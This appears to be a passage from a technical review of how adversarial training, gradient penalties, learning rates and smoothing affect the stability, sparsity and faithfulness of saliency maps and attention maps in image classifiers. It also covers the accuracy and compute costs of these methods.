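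Natural images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, model this part as a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. Near an image $x$, let $P$ be the projection onto the directions that stay on the manifold. Random noise $u$ then has a component $u_{\text{off}} = (I-P)u$ that leaves it. For small Gaussian noise, the first-order approximation $f(x+u) - f(x) \approx \nabla f(x) \cdot u$ gives

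$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}}) - f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u) - f(x))^2\big]} \approx \frac{\|(I-P)\nabla f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2} .$$

The left side measures how much of the network's sensitivity comes from changes that leave the manifold. The right side is the share of the squared gradient that points off the manifold. A network that is mostly insensitive to off-manifold noise therefore has gradients that point in directions where real images vary.

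A linear model with two features shows why natural training can give less coherent saliency maps. Suppose $x_2$ is zero in every training example. The derivative of the loss with respect to $w_2$ is proportional to $x_2$, so $w_2$ keeps its random starting value. If the weights end up as $(3,4)$, then $16/25$, or 64%, of the squared norm of the input gradient comes from a feature that never varies in the data. Adversarial training also perturbs $x_2$, so a non-zero $w_2$ raises the worst-case loss without helping to predict the label. Training therefore shrinks $w_2$ towards zero but keeps $w_1$, which is needed for prediction.

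Srinivas and colleagues make this argument for robust training in general. A robustness penalty reduces a network's sensitivity in all input directions, but the task loss counteracts this only along the data manifold. On this account, the noise in a normally trained network's saliency map reflects real sensitivity that training never removed. This fits Ross and Doshi-Velez's earlier warning that smoothing a noisy map can hide what the network responds to.

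The image manifold is too broad to explain why saliency maps highlight objects, because backgrounds also vary along it. Srinivas and colleagues divide each image into a signal, which carries information about the label, and a distractor, which does not. They prove that the gradients of a classifier with the lowest possible error lie only on the signal, and hypothesize that gradients look right to people if and only if they lie only on the signal.

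Their experiments found off-manifold robustness in models that used adversarial training, gradient-norm penalties or randomised smoothing, which averages predictions over noisy inputs. They measured how well the models' gradients matched human perception by comparing them with the gradients of a generative model of images, and this similarity correlated well with off-manifold robustness. They also distinguish weak, "Bayes-aligned" and excessive robustness, which affect gradients and accuracy differently, so more robustness is not always better.

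This explanation covers all the training methods that produce coherent maps, including those with Euclidean limits, but its account of objects and backgrounds is less secure. Srinivas and colleagues concede that MNIST has no distractor under their definition, because the whole digit is informative and the background is zero. Datasets with many diverse classes also have no distractor, because the background can itself indicate the class. The comparison with a generative model also favours maps that resemble natural images, but if a network recognises sled dogs by the snow around them, a faithful map should highlight the snow.

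### Sparser maps and two kinds of stability

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) measured several properties of the maps on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes). They compared natural training, adversarial training with a per-pixel limit on the perturbation, and adversarial training with an added smoothing step, described below. Each result is an average over 1,000 test images that all three networks classified correctly.

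They measured sparsity with the Gini index, which is 0 if all pixels have equal scores and approaches 1 if a single pixel has the entire attribution. To test stability under input changes, they added Gaussian noise to an image without changing the predicted class and compared the two maps by structural similarity. Adversarial training improved this stability on all three datasets. The result was different for relative output stability (ROS), which compares the change in the attribution with the change in the logits $z$:

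$$\mathrm{ROS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\big\|\big(\phi(x) - \phi(x')\big)/\phi(x)\big\|}{\max\big(\|z(x) - z(x')\|,\ \varepsilon_{\min}\big)} .$$

The division by $\phi(x)$ is feature by feature, and $\varepsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. Lower values are better. The faithfulness test, ROAD, replaces the highest-scoring pixels with values estimated from their neighbours and measures how far performance drops. A higher ROAD score is better. Each table cell lists results for natural training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with smoothing, in that order.

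| Dataset | Explainer | Gini index | ROS | ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Input gradient | 0.54 / 0.74 / 0.73 | 11.03 / 13.12 / 11.77 | 0.22 / 0.21 / 0.23 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Integrated Gradients | 0.77 / 0.83 / 0.82 | 7.26 / 9.19 / 8.56 | 0.32 / 0.31 / 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | Input gradient | 0.49 / 0.68 / 0.67 | 2.33 / 2.55 / 2.54 | 0.20 / 0.23 / 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Integrated Gradients | 0.61 / 0.71 / 0.71 | 4.25 / 4.48 / 4.36 | 0.42 / 0.49 / 0.49 |
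| ImageNette | Input gradient | 0.51 / 0.53 / 0.54 | 2.74 / 2.88 / 2.77 | 0.13 / 0.13 / 0.19 |
| ImageNette | Integrated Gradients | 0.63 / 0.66 / 0.67 | 5.56 / 5.60 / 5.57 | 0.33 / 0.40 / 0.38 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser in all six comparisons but worsened relative output stability (ROS) in all six. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that an adversarially trained model's explanations can change even when its logits barely change.

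The higher ROS values may partly result from the robustness and sparsity that adversarial training is supposed to provide, which would make them less worrying. Adversarial training makes the logits less sensitive to small input changes, which reduces the denominator of ROS. If it cut the change in the attribution by 20% and the change in the logits by 50%, ROS would rise by 60% even though the attribution had become more stable. Sparse maps also contain many scores close to zero, and a change from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as much as a change from 1 to 2. Reporting the numerator and denominator separately would settle whether these effects explain the higher values.

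The gains in ROAD are modest and appear in only some comparisons. They are also hard to compare between networks, because a network that is more sensitive to missing pixels loses more performance whichever pixels are removed. Measuring each network's performance as pixels are removed in random order would have provided a baseline.

### Smoothing inside the network

To improve ROS, Bhusal and colleagues add a smoothing block after the network's first convolutional or residual block. A convolutional network represents an image as a stack of feature maps, $A$. The new block blurs each map with a Gaussian filter $G_\sigma$ over $3 \times 3$ positions, mixes the blurred maps with trainable weights, and adds the result to the original:

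$$A \mapsto A + \mathrm{Conv}_{1\times1}\big(G_\sigma(A)\big) .$$

The filter has no trainable weights, and the rest of training is unchanged. The idea is that rapid variation in the feature maps makes the input gradient vary rapidly too.

Smoothing lowered ROS relative to adversarial training in all six comparisons, but never to the level of natural training. On CIFAR-10, the improvement for the input gradient was only 0.01. For Integrated Gradients, the paper reports the value after smoothing as both 4.36 and 4.16, a discrepancy larger than the improvement from 4.48 to 4.36. Other filters gave mixed results. Mean and median filters reduced ROS below the level of natural training on ImageNette but made it worse for Integrated Gradients on Fashion-MNIST.

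Smoothing also increased the structural similarity of maps under noise, especially on ImageNette. Part of this gain may come directly from the filter, because backpropagation passes the input gradient through the same Gaussian filter, which blurs it. The map is still correct for the new network, but a blurred map tends to look more stable, as the previous section showed. Bhusal and colleagues did not test smoothing with natural training, so it is unclear how much of the effect depends on adversarial training.

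Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images from 90.9% to 80.5%, and smoothing hardly changed that. On ImageNette, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 70.8%, and to 66.6% with smoothing.

Bhusal and colleagues then showed gradient maps to 65 graduate students with at least a year of experience in computer vision. Each student rated 60 maps, made by the three networks for 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The maps appeared in random order, and the students did not know which network had produced each one. They rated each map on a five-point scale for whether it gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification.

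| Mean rating | Natural training | Adversarial training | With smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust in the classification | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

When the students saw the three maps side by side, 58% chose the smoothed network's map as the easiest to understand, 27% chose the adversarially trained network's, and 15% chose the naturally trained network's. Students often described the naturally trained maps as too noisy and the adversarially trained ones as sharp but incomplete.

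Adversarial training clearly made the maps more appealing, but the ratings rose only to around the middle of the scale. Smoothing added little to trust. The study did not test whether the students understood the networks better, for example by asking them to predict an output or spot a mistake. A map that looks like the object can raise trust in a classification even if the network did not use the object. In ExpO's user study, by contrast, participants had to use the explanations to change a prediction.

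### Benefits that depend on the explainer

Explainers that do not use input gradients may not benefit from adversarial training. *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (2022) compared naturally and adversarially trained image networks using gradient-based methods, methods like Grad-CAM, and perturbation-based methods like LIME. It evaluated the explanations with insertion, deletion and two measures of how well the attribution located the object.

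The adversarially trained networks did better with gradient-based explainers but not with the other two kinds. On the ImageNet images, the naturally trained networks did better with perturbation-based explainers. This fits the off-manifold noise account. Perturbation-based explainers average the effects of large changes to whole regions, so small irregularities in the gradient affect them less, and adversarial training has less to repair.

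*How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* also tested AdvProp, a method that trains on both ordinary and adversarial images. AdvProp networks were more accurate than naturally trained ones and scored better on every measure except deletion, so a milder form of adversarial training may provide some of the benefit without the loss of accuracy.

### Coherent maps and faithfulness

Most tests of faithfulness remove pixels and rerun the same network, which may respond erratically to the altered images. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021), by Shah and colleagues, avoids this by retraining. Their test, DiffROAR, ranks the pixels of every image by the size of their gradients. It then trains one new network on images with only the highest-ranked pixels and another on images with only the lowest-ranked. If the gradients highlight useful features, the first network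 should be more accurate.

On four image datasets, the gradients of adversarially trained networks passed this test, while those of naturally trained networks often failed it. Passing is better evidence than visual appeal because it shows that the highlighted pixels contain information about the label. It does not show that the original network used those pixels, since the retrained networks learn from scratch. A map could pass by highlighting an informative part of the object that the original network ignored.

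Shah and colleagues built a dataset with known informative features, BlockMNIST, to find out why the gradients of naturally trained networks fail to single out such features. Each image has a block containing a digit and a block containing an uninformative pattern, and either one can be on top. The gradients of naturally trained networks highlighted both blocks. Shah and colleagues explain this by feature leakage, meaning that the gradient for one image also highlights places where other images have their informative features. They prove that leakage occurs in very wide networks with one hidden layer, naturally trained on a simplified version of the data.

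A model with two features shows how leakage arises and why adversarial training can reduce it. Suppose each input has a signal of $+1$ or $-1$ in one position and 0 in the other, and the label is the sign of the signal. The function $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$ classifies every input correctly. At $(1,0)$ its gradient is $(1,1)$, so the empty position scores as high as the one with the signal. The gradient is accurate, because changing the empty position would change the output, but that position contributed nothing to this prediction.

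If an attacker can change each position by up to 0.2, the worst-case score at $(1,0)$ is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. Suppose the model is instead $f(x) = h(x_1) + h(x_2)$, where $h(v)$ is zero for $|v| \le 0.2$ and changes linearly outside that range, reaching 1 at $v = 1$ and $-1$ at $v = -1$. The score at $(1,0)$ is still 1, but the worst case improves to $h(0.8) = 0.75$. The gradient there is now $(1.25, 0)$, which highlights only the occupied position.

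The $\ell_1$ expansion gives the same two worst-case scores, $1 - 0.2 \times 2 = 0.6$ and $1 - 0.2 \times 1.25 = 0.75$. An attacker with a Euclidean limit of 0.2 could reduce the two functions' scores from 1 to 0.72 and 0.75, so training with that limit also favours $h$, but by a smaller margin. This gives a reason, which the linear argument did not, for a robust network's map to follow the individual image. It also shows that such a map can require a less linear function, since $h$ has kinks, unlike $x_1 + x_2$.

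In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) formalize the point, made earlier about ExpO, that a local explanation reveals little unless the model is known to be simple nearby. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that could have produced the prediction. Gradients are informative if the function's gradients and curvature are known to be small, but not if the function is only known to be differentiable. Robust training can help satisfy the first condition, but a coherent map does not prove that it holds. Günther and colleagues developed their theory for tabular data and leave its consequences for images to future work.

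### Agreement on robust networks

None of these studies directly measures how closely two explainers agree on an adversarially trained network, so they provide only indirect evidence of better agreement. Other studies may have measured this directly.

The results for low-curvature networks showed that adversarial training reduces relative curvature, which should bring the plain gradient closer to SmoothGrad. Etmann and colleagues found that, on ImageNet, the share of the margin given by $x \cdot \nabla m(x)$ grew from about 40% to almost 100% as the gradient penalty increased. In a ReLU network with no bias terms, that share is exactly 100% and the gradient is constant along the line from the zero input to $x$, so gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline give identical attributions. A strongly regularised network may come close to this, although the totals can match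 even when the scores for individual pixels differ.

In the ROAD results of Bhusal and colleagues, the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients still disagree substantially after adversarial training. ROAD uses only the order in which an explainer ranks the pixels, so two explainers with the same ranking should get nearly the same score. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the gradient scored 0.23 and Integrated Gradients 0.49. Adversarial training widened the gap between them slightly on CIFAR-10, from 0.22 to 0.26, and on ImageNette from 0.20 to 0.27. At least some of this gap must come from the two explainers' different units. Comparing the gradient with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input with Integrated Gradients, would avoid this mismatch.

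## What stability costs in accuracy and computing time

The reported effects of these methods on accuracy and computing time are hard to compare because researchers tested them on different networks and datasets and with different attacks. For a like-for-like comparison, Mehrpanah and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, from scratch on ImageNette in seven ways. They then attacked the attributions of all the trained networks in the same way.

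### Seven training choices under one attack

The baseline is natural training with a low learning rate, the number that scales each weight update. One alternative only raises this rate, by a factor of 100 for ResNet-50. Another adds the gradient-norm penalty of Ross and Doshi-Velez, which Mehrpanah and colleagues call explicit curvature regularization. A third is adversarial training, which they run with a single attack step per update. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is similar but perturbs the weights instead of the input. The last two alternatives use a smoother activation function, such as softplus instead of ReLU, and introduce it either before or after training.

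For each of 500 images, the attack searches for a nearby input whose gradient map points in a different direction from the original image's map. Sensitivity is the distance between the two maps after scaling each to length 1, minus a very small penalty for changing the network's output. When the angle between the maps is $\alpha$, the distance is $2\sin(\alpha/2)$, so a sensitivity of 0.61 corresponds to about 36 degrees and 0.10 to about 6 degrees.

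| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy (%) | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT accuracy (%) | ViT sensitivity | Passes per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 77 | 0.61 | 67 | 0.11 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Larger learning rate | 83 | 0.10 | 73 | 0.07 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 84 | 0.11 | 74 | 0.08 | 1 forward, 2 backward |
| Adversarial training | 78 | 0.21 | 68 | 0.08 | 2 forward, 2 backward |
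| SAM | 79 | 0.30 | 66 | 0.10 | 2 forward, 2 backward |
| Smooth activation before training | 75 | 0.10 | 63 | 0.07 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Smooth activation after training | 10 | 0.00 | 59 | 0.06 | 1 forward, 1 backward |

Training with the gradient-norm penalty took about four times as long as training the baseline. Ross and Doshi-Velez reported that the same penalty slightly more than doubled training time on small networks, so the overhead varies with the set-up.

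The last row shows why stability should not be reported without accuracy. Its ResNet-50 would be the best network in the table by sensitivity alone, but its 10% accuracy is no better than chance on ImageNette's ten classes. The network's weights suit ReLU, which returns 0 for an input of 0, whereas this softplus returns 0.69, and such errors probably build up over many layers. A developer could keep the ReLU network for predictions and use the softplus copy only for explanations, but the attributions would then describe a network with chance-level accuracy.

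The row for the larger learning rate is also natural training, with nothing added to the loss. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained the baseline and all the alternatives at a low rate because several of the alternatives diverged at higher ones. The penalty's seven-point gain is therefore over a network that ordinary tuning would have improved anyway. Compared with natural training at the larger rate, the penalty adds one point of accuracy and no stability, and it takes about four times the computation. The experiments do not show whether combining the penalty with the larger rate would do better.

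The result for adversarial training is weak evidence of how much accuracy the method usually loses, because the training attacks were tiny. For ResNet-50, they were limited to 0.0001, less than a hundredth of the 4/255 that is standard for ImageNet. Bhusal and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered accuracy on ImageNette from 96.3% to 70.8%. Their 96.3% also shows that none of the networks in the table is close to the accuracy possible on this dataset.

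The attack on the attributions may have been weak too. For the ResNet-50 with the larger learning rate, random noise gave an average sensitivity of 0.15, more than the attack's 0.10. An attack that searches for the worst input in a neighbourhood should find sensitivity at least as high as random noise does there, so either the noise was larger or the attack missed much worse inputs. The attack took ten steps of size 0.01 within a radius of 1, so it may have covered only a tenth of the permitted distance. Under random noise, the larger learning rate reduced sensitivity only from 0.23 to 0.15.

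The ranking also changes with the dataset and the explainer. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the gradient-norm penalty raised the sensitivity of gradient maps from 0.35 to 0.57, while the larger learning rate lowered it to 0.24 and adversarial training lowered it to 0.18. For the same network, the larger rate slightly raised the sensitivity of Integrated Gradients, from 0.11 to 0.14. All the datasets were small, and Mehrpanah and colleagues did not test pretrained models, which most developers would start from. They also stopped training at a fixed training loss, so the networks fit the training data about equally well, but their accuracies are not the best each method can achieve.

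### How the learning rate affects input curvature

Suppose the loss near a minimum is $\tfrac12 c\,\theta^2$ for a single weight $\theta$, so its curvature is $c$. A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta c\,\theta = (1 - \eta c)\,\theta .$$

The weight approaches a minimum with curvature $c$ only if $c < 2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Training can therefore settle in minima with a curvature below 400 at a rate of 0.005, but only below 4 at a rate of 0.5, so a large learning rate tends to lead to flatter minima. Mehrpanah and colleagues choose a rate close to the edge of stability, beyond which training diverges.

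Flatness in the weights matters for attributions because a network multiplies its inputs by weights, so changing one resembles changing the other. For a single unit $f(x) = v\,s(wx)$, where $s$ is the activation function, the derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial w} = v\,s'(wx)\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} = v\,s'(wx)\,w, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\Big)^2 = \frac{w^2}{x^2}\Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial w}\Big)^2 .$$

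If the output responds weakly to the weight, it also responds weakly to the input, unless $w$ is large compared with $x$. For deep networks, earlier research gives an inequality in which a factor $c(x)$, summed over the layers, takes the place of $x^2/w^2$. Mehrpanah and colleagues combine the two steps into an approximate limit on the input curvature,

$$\lambda_{\max} \lesssim \frac{2}{\eta\, c(x)},$$

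where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian.

The argument assumes a smooth loss, training with plain stochastic gradient descent close to convergence, and a $c(x)$ that does not fall as the learning rate rises. On a small MNIST network, $c(x)$ did rise with the rate. But lowering the limit on curvature does not guarantee lower curvature, since a network trained at a low rate may already be far below its own limit. The derivation also keeps only the same part of the Hessian as SSR does. With two classes, that part affects only the gradient's length, while the sensitivity score measures only its direction. The theory is therefore better at explaining why a larger rate gives smaller gradients than why the maps became more stable, so the case for the method depends mostly on the experiments.

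Vision transformers diverged when the whole network used a large learning rate, so Mehrpanah and colleagues trained the final classification layer at a tenth of the rate used for the other layers.

### Why attention maps often gain nothing

Many users explain vision transformers by the attention weights of image patches. A softmax turns the patches' scores into positive weights that sum to 1. With two patches whose scores differ by $d$, the first patch's weight is $1/(1+e^{-d})$. If the network can only produce differences between $-0.1$ and $0.1$, this weight stays between 0.475 and 0.525, so no attack can change it by more than 0.05. If differences can range from $-5$ to 5, an attack might move the weight from 0.007 to 0.993.

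A larger learning rate produces larger weights in the layers that compute the attention scores, so the scores can span a wider range. Mehrpanah and colleagues express this through entropy, which is highest when all patches get equal attention. They prove that the lower the entropy a layer can reach, the more its attention map can change. Reducing the input curvature does not remove this potential for change.

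On ImageNette, the larger learning rate raised the sensitivity of attention rollout, which combines the attention maps of all layers, from 0.12 to 0.35, and the gradient-norm penalty raised it to 0.30. The baseline's maps were stable partly because they contained little information, as were the explanations of the ResNet-50 with chance-level accuracy. The maps had an average entropy of 5.26 out of a maximum of 5.27, so they spread attention almost equally across all patches.

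To test whether softmax was responsible, Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced it with a form of attention whose weights need not sum to 1. The larger learning rate then reduced the sensitivity of rollout from 0.29 to 0.17, but it still raised the sensitivity of a method that combines attention with gradients from 0.73 to 1.01. The replacement worked with only one of the activation functions they tried, GELU, and it prevents developers from reusing pretrained weights. On CIFAR-10, the larger rate cut the sensitivity of the final layer's attention from 0.91 to almost zero even with softmax, although rollout became slightly more sensitive.

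### Useful features that an attacker can reverse

Several methods in the table raised accuracy, yet most robust training lowers it. Tsipras and colleagues offer an explanation: some features predict the label well but are fragile, so a robust network has to give them up. In their data model, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}, \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1).$$

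(Here $\eta$ is the average strength of a weak feature, not a learning rate.)

When $p = 0.95$, $d = 900$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the strong feature $x_1$ alone predicts the label with 95% accuracy. A single weak feature has the right sign only 54% of the time, but the average of all 900 has a mean of $0.1y$ and a standard deviation of $1/30$, so its sign is correct 99.9% of the time. Natural training therefore relies on the weak features.

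An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.2 can shift all the weak features towards the wrong class. This moves their average from $0.1y$ to $-0.1y$, and the accuracy of the weak-feature classifier falls to 0.1%. The same attack moves $x_1$ only from 1 to 0.8, so the strong feature still gives 95% accuracy. Adversarial training therefore drops the weak features and loses 4.9 percentage points of ordinary accuracy.

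No cleverer classifier avoids the conflict. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if ordinary accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, accuracy under this attack is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

For $p = 0.95$ this bound is $19\delta$, so a classifier with 99% accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under attack, because the attacker can make two situations look identical. Suppose $x_1$ is positive and the weak features point to the negative class. This could be an unaltered negative example whose strong feature is misleading, which happens for 5% of negative examples. It could also be a positive example with a correct strong feature and reversed weak features, which the attacker can produce from 95% of positive examples. The classifier has to give both the same answer, and the ratio of 95% to 5% gives the factor of 19 in the bound.

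*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) provides evidence that real images contain such features. It describes a training set in which each image had fragile features of its assigned class but still looked to people like its original class. Networks trained on these seemingly mislabelled images nevertheless performed well on ordinary test images.

In the data model, the loss of accuracy depends on how the training limits perturbations. Under a Euclidean limit, the attacker has to divide a fixed total length among all 900 weak features. Bringing their average to zero takes a change of length 3, compared with 1 for $x_1$, so the weak features are now more robust. A penalty on the Euclidean length of the gradient would not stop the classifier from using them either. A curvature penalty doesn't reduce accuracy in this model, since both classifiers are linear, but it would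 if the label depended on a product such as $x_1x_2$.

### Why a penalty can raise accuracy when data are scarce

The weak features are only useful if there are enough examples to learn their directions. Suppose a simple learner gives each weak feature a weight equal to its average agreement with the label over $N$ training examples. Each weight is then 0.1 plus a random error of about $1/\sqrt N$, and the classifier's accuracy is approximately

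$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d\,\eta^2}{\sqrt{d\,(\eta^2 + 1/N)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 10 examples, accuracy is about 82%, well below the 95% that $x_1$ achieves on its own. With 100 examples, it is about 98%. Training that shifts weight from the weak features to $x_1$ would therefore help with 10 examples and hurt with 100.

Tsipras and colleagues saw the same reversal in real networks, most clearly on MNIST. Adversarially trained networks were more accurate on ordinary test images than naturally trained ones when there were few training images, but less accurate when there were many. Scarce data may also partly explain why the gradient-norm penalty raised accuracy on ImageNette, though the baseline's low learning rate is another possible cause.

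The effect of more data on the gap is less clear. In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), the gap on CIFAR-10 shrank as the training set grew, and extrapolation suggested that enough data would close it. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that more data can widen the gap in some simple models. According to *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020), more data can even lower a robust model's accuracy on unperturbed inputs. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) shows that simplified transformers can lose accuracy even with infinite data. These results are compatible because the outcome depends on whether the robust features alone are sufficient. They are not sufficient in the model of Tsipras and colleagues, where $x_1$ is wrong 5% of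 the time regardless of the number of examples.

### Current accuracy figures for adversarial training

Papers on robust networks rarely report how accurate the same architecture is after natural training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) provides this comparison for 186 models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. The table gives the models' average accuracy on unperturbed images and the average gap between each model and a naturally trained network with the same or a similar architecture.

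| Dataset and limit on the perturbation | Robust models | Average accuracy (%) | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 98 | 87.5 | $-7.6$ |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.5 | 20 | 91.8 | $-3.5$ |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 38 | 66.6 | $-17.5$ |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 30 | 73.1 | $-8.5$ |

The best models do better than these averages. The most robust CIFAR-10 model under the per-pixel limit reaches 93.6% accuracy on unperturbed images, and the most robust ImageNet model reaches 78.8%. In 2018, Tsipras and colleagues saw CIFAR-10 accuracy fall by 12.6 points, from 92.2% to 79.6%, with the same limit of 8/255. The loss of accuracy has become smaller since then, but some remains.

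The gaps are approximate because Bunzel took the naturally trained accuracies from published papers and model collections, which used different training recipes. More than half of the CIFAR-10 comparisons pair a robust model with a naturally trained model of a related architecture, although exact matches alone give a similar gap of 7.9 points. About a quarter of the robust models under the CIFAR-10 per-pixel limit trained on extra data, which probably makes the gap look smaller. The newest models date from 2024. The leaderboard measures only predictions, so it does not show how much attribution stability comes with the lost accuracy.

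### Choosing how much stability to buy

The next table lists the reported effects of individual methods on accuracy and computing time. The rows can't be ranked because their datasets, baselines and measures of success differ.

| Method | Dataset | Accuracy (%) | Agreement or stability | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEAR, $\lambda = 0.5$ | California Housing | 84.9 → 83.2 | SmoothGrad and LIME agree on 56% → 79% of feature pairs | Gradients along a path |
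| Hessian penalty, $\lambda = 10^{-6}$ | CIFAR-10 | 88.8 → 88.2 | Correlation under noise 0.49 → 0.73 | 2 backward passes |
| LCNN | CIFAR-100 | 77.4 → 77.3 | Relative curvature 271 → 70 | 1.6 times the training time |
| IG-SUM-NORM | Fashion-MNIST | 90.9 → 85.4 | Overlap under attack 39% → 72% | Hundreds of gradients |
| AAT | Restricted ImageNet | 89.1 → 88.4 | Overlap under attack 8% → 91% | Second derivatives in every attack step |
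| Adversarial training | Restricted ImageNet | 89.1 → 80.0 | Overlap under attack 8% → 81% | 1 forward and 1 backward pass per attack step |
| Larger learning rate | ImageNette | 77 → 83 | Sensitivity 0.61 → 0.10 | None |

The differences in computation are larger than those in accuracy. Adversarial training with ten attack steps needs about 11 times as many passes as natural training. On MNIST, IG-SUM-NORM uses 40 attack steps with 5 or 10 path points each, so every update requires 200 to 400 gradients, and the software has to differentiate through all of them. This extra computation occurs only during training, whereas an explainer that averages many gradients, such as SmoothGrad, adds computation to every explanation.

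In most of these methods, the developer chooses the regularisation weight $\lambda$. Its values are not comparable between methods, because the explanation terms have different scales and PEAR also lowers the weight on the task loss. A sensible approach is to train with several values of $\lambda$, each about ten times the last, and plot validation accuracy against stability for the explainer that people will use. The developer decides beforehand how much accuracy to give up, then picks the most stable network within that limit.

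With the Hessian penalty of Dombrowski and colleagues, a developer willing to lose one point of accuracy would choose $\lambda = 10^{-6}$, and one willing to lose three would choose $10^{-4}$. Hardly anyone would have a reason to raise $\lambda$ to $10^{-2}$, which lowers accuracy by another 3.8 points and adds only 0.02 to the correlation.

The same plot should include naturally trained networks with several learning rates, since one of them might already be stable enough. Each setting should be averaged over several training runs. Ivankay and colleagues found that stability can vary widely with the starting weights, so the apparent best $\lambda$ from a single run could be due to chance.

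## Whether training changes the model or only its explanations

When training makes a network's explanations more stable at the same accuracy, the network may have learned to use the data differently, or its attributions may have become tidier while its behaviour stayed the same. Comparing accuracy doesn't distinguish these cases, so it helps to check separately whether training has changed the function the network computes, its predictions on real data, and its reliance on individual features.

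If the explainer, its baseline and its random samples stay fixed, training can change a network's attributions only by changing the function the network computes. The explainer computes its scores from that function, so two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions. But the function can change only where no real data fall, for example on the path from the baseline or at inputs with some features switched off.

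### Same predictions, different reliance

Suppose two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are always equal in the data. The table compares four functions at the input $(1,1)$, with a baseline of zero for SHAP.

| Function | Output at $(1,1)$ | Gradient | SHAP | Output if only $x_2$ drops to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| $2x_1 - x_2$ | 1 | (2, −1) | (2, −1) | 2 |
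| $x_1 + 0.001\sin(1000x_2)$ | 1.001 | (1, 0.56) | (1, 0.001) | 1 |

The first three functions give identical predictions on all real data, but they rely on different features. Their predictions differ only on inputs that break the link between the features, such as $(1,0)$. The choice between these functions therefore matters in practice only if the link might break after deployment.

The last function has a ripple like the one that ExpO's fidelity term can miss. It makes almost the same predictions as $x_1$ alone and barely relies on $x_2$. A curvature penalty that removed the ripple would hardly change the model, but the gradient would describe it better. So training that changes little besides the explanations can still make them more faithful.

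### Adding the same function to every logit

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, give a case in which attributions change and predictions do not change at all. A classifier converts its logits $f_1, \dots, f_C$ into probabilities with the softmax function,

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}} .$$

Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit multiplies the softmax numerator and denominator by $e^{g(x)}$, which cancels. The probabilities, the loss and the loss gradient therefore stay the same for every input. But the gradient of a single logit becomes $\nabla f_i + \nabla g$, which can be anything because $g$ is arbitrary.

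For example, a model with two classes might have logits $x_1$ and $-x_1$. At $x_1 = 1$, the first class has probability 0.88. Adding $5x_2$ to both logits leaves this probability at 0.88 whatever the value of $x_2$, but changes the gradient of the first logit from $(1,0)$ to $(1,5)$. The attribution now ranks $x_2$ first, although $x_2$ has no effect on any probability.

The same trick could satisfy a consensus loss that compares logit attributions, as PEAR's does. In the worked example for PEAR, the gradient was $(0.5, 0.3, -0.1)$ and the average gradient along the path was $(0.4, 0.5, -0.2)$. If the network adds $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ to every logit, both vectors gain $(1,2,3)$ and the task loss doesn't change. The Spearman correlation rises from 0.5 to 1, the Pearson from 0.89 to 0.97, and the consensus score from 0.60 to 0.99. A larger shared term would bring the score closer to 1.

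PEAR's training did more than add a shared term $g$ to every logit, because accuracy fell and a shared term leaves predictions unchanged. But we can't tell from the published results how much of the gain in agreement came from such a term. LIME and SHAP also agreed more on these networks, but a shared term would raise their agreement too if both explainers scored logits. Explaining the difference between two logits would avoid the problem, since $g$ cancels.

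This trick does not affect loss gradients, but Srinivas and Fleuret show that a small oscillation in the loss can still distort them. They add that when the network is very confident, both the loss and its gradient are close to zero, so noise from training can dominate the gradient. Other experiments have changed a network's explanations while leaving its predictions nearly the same.

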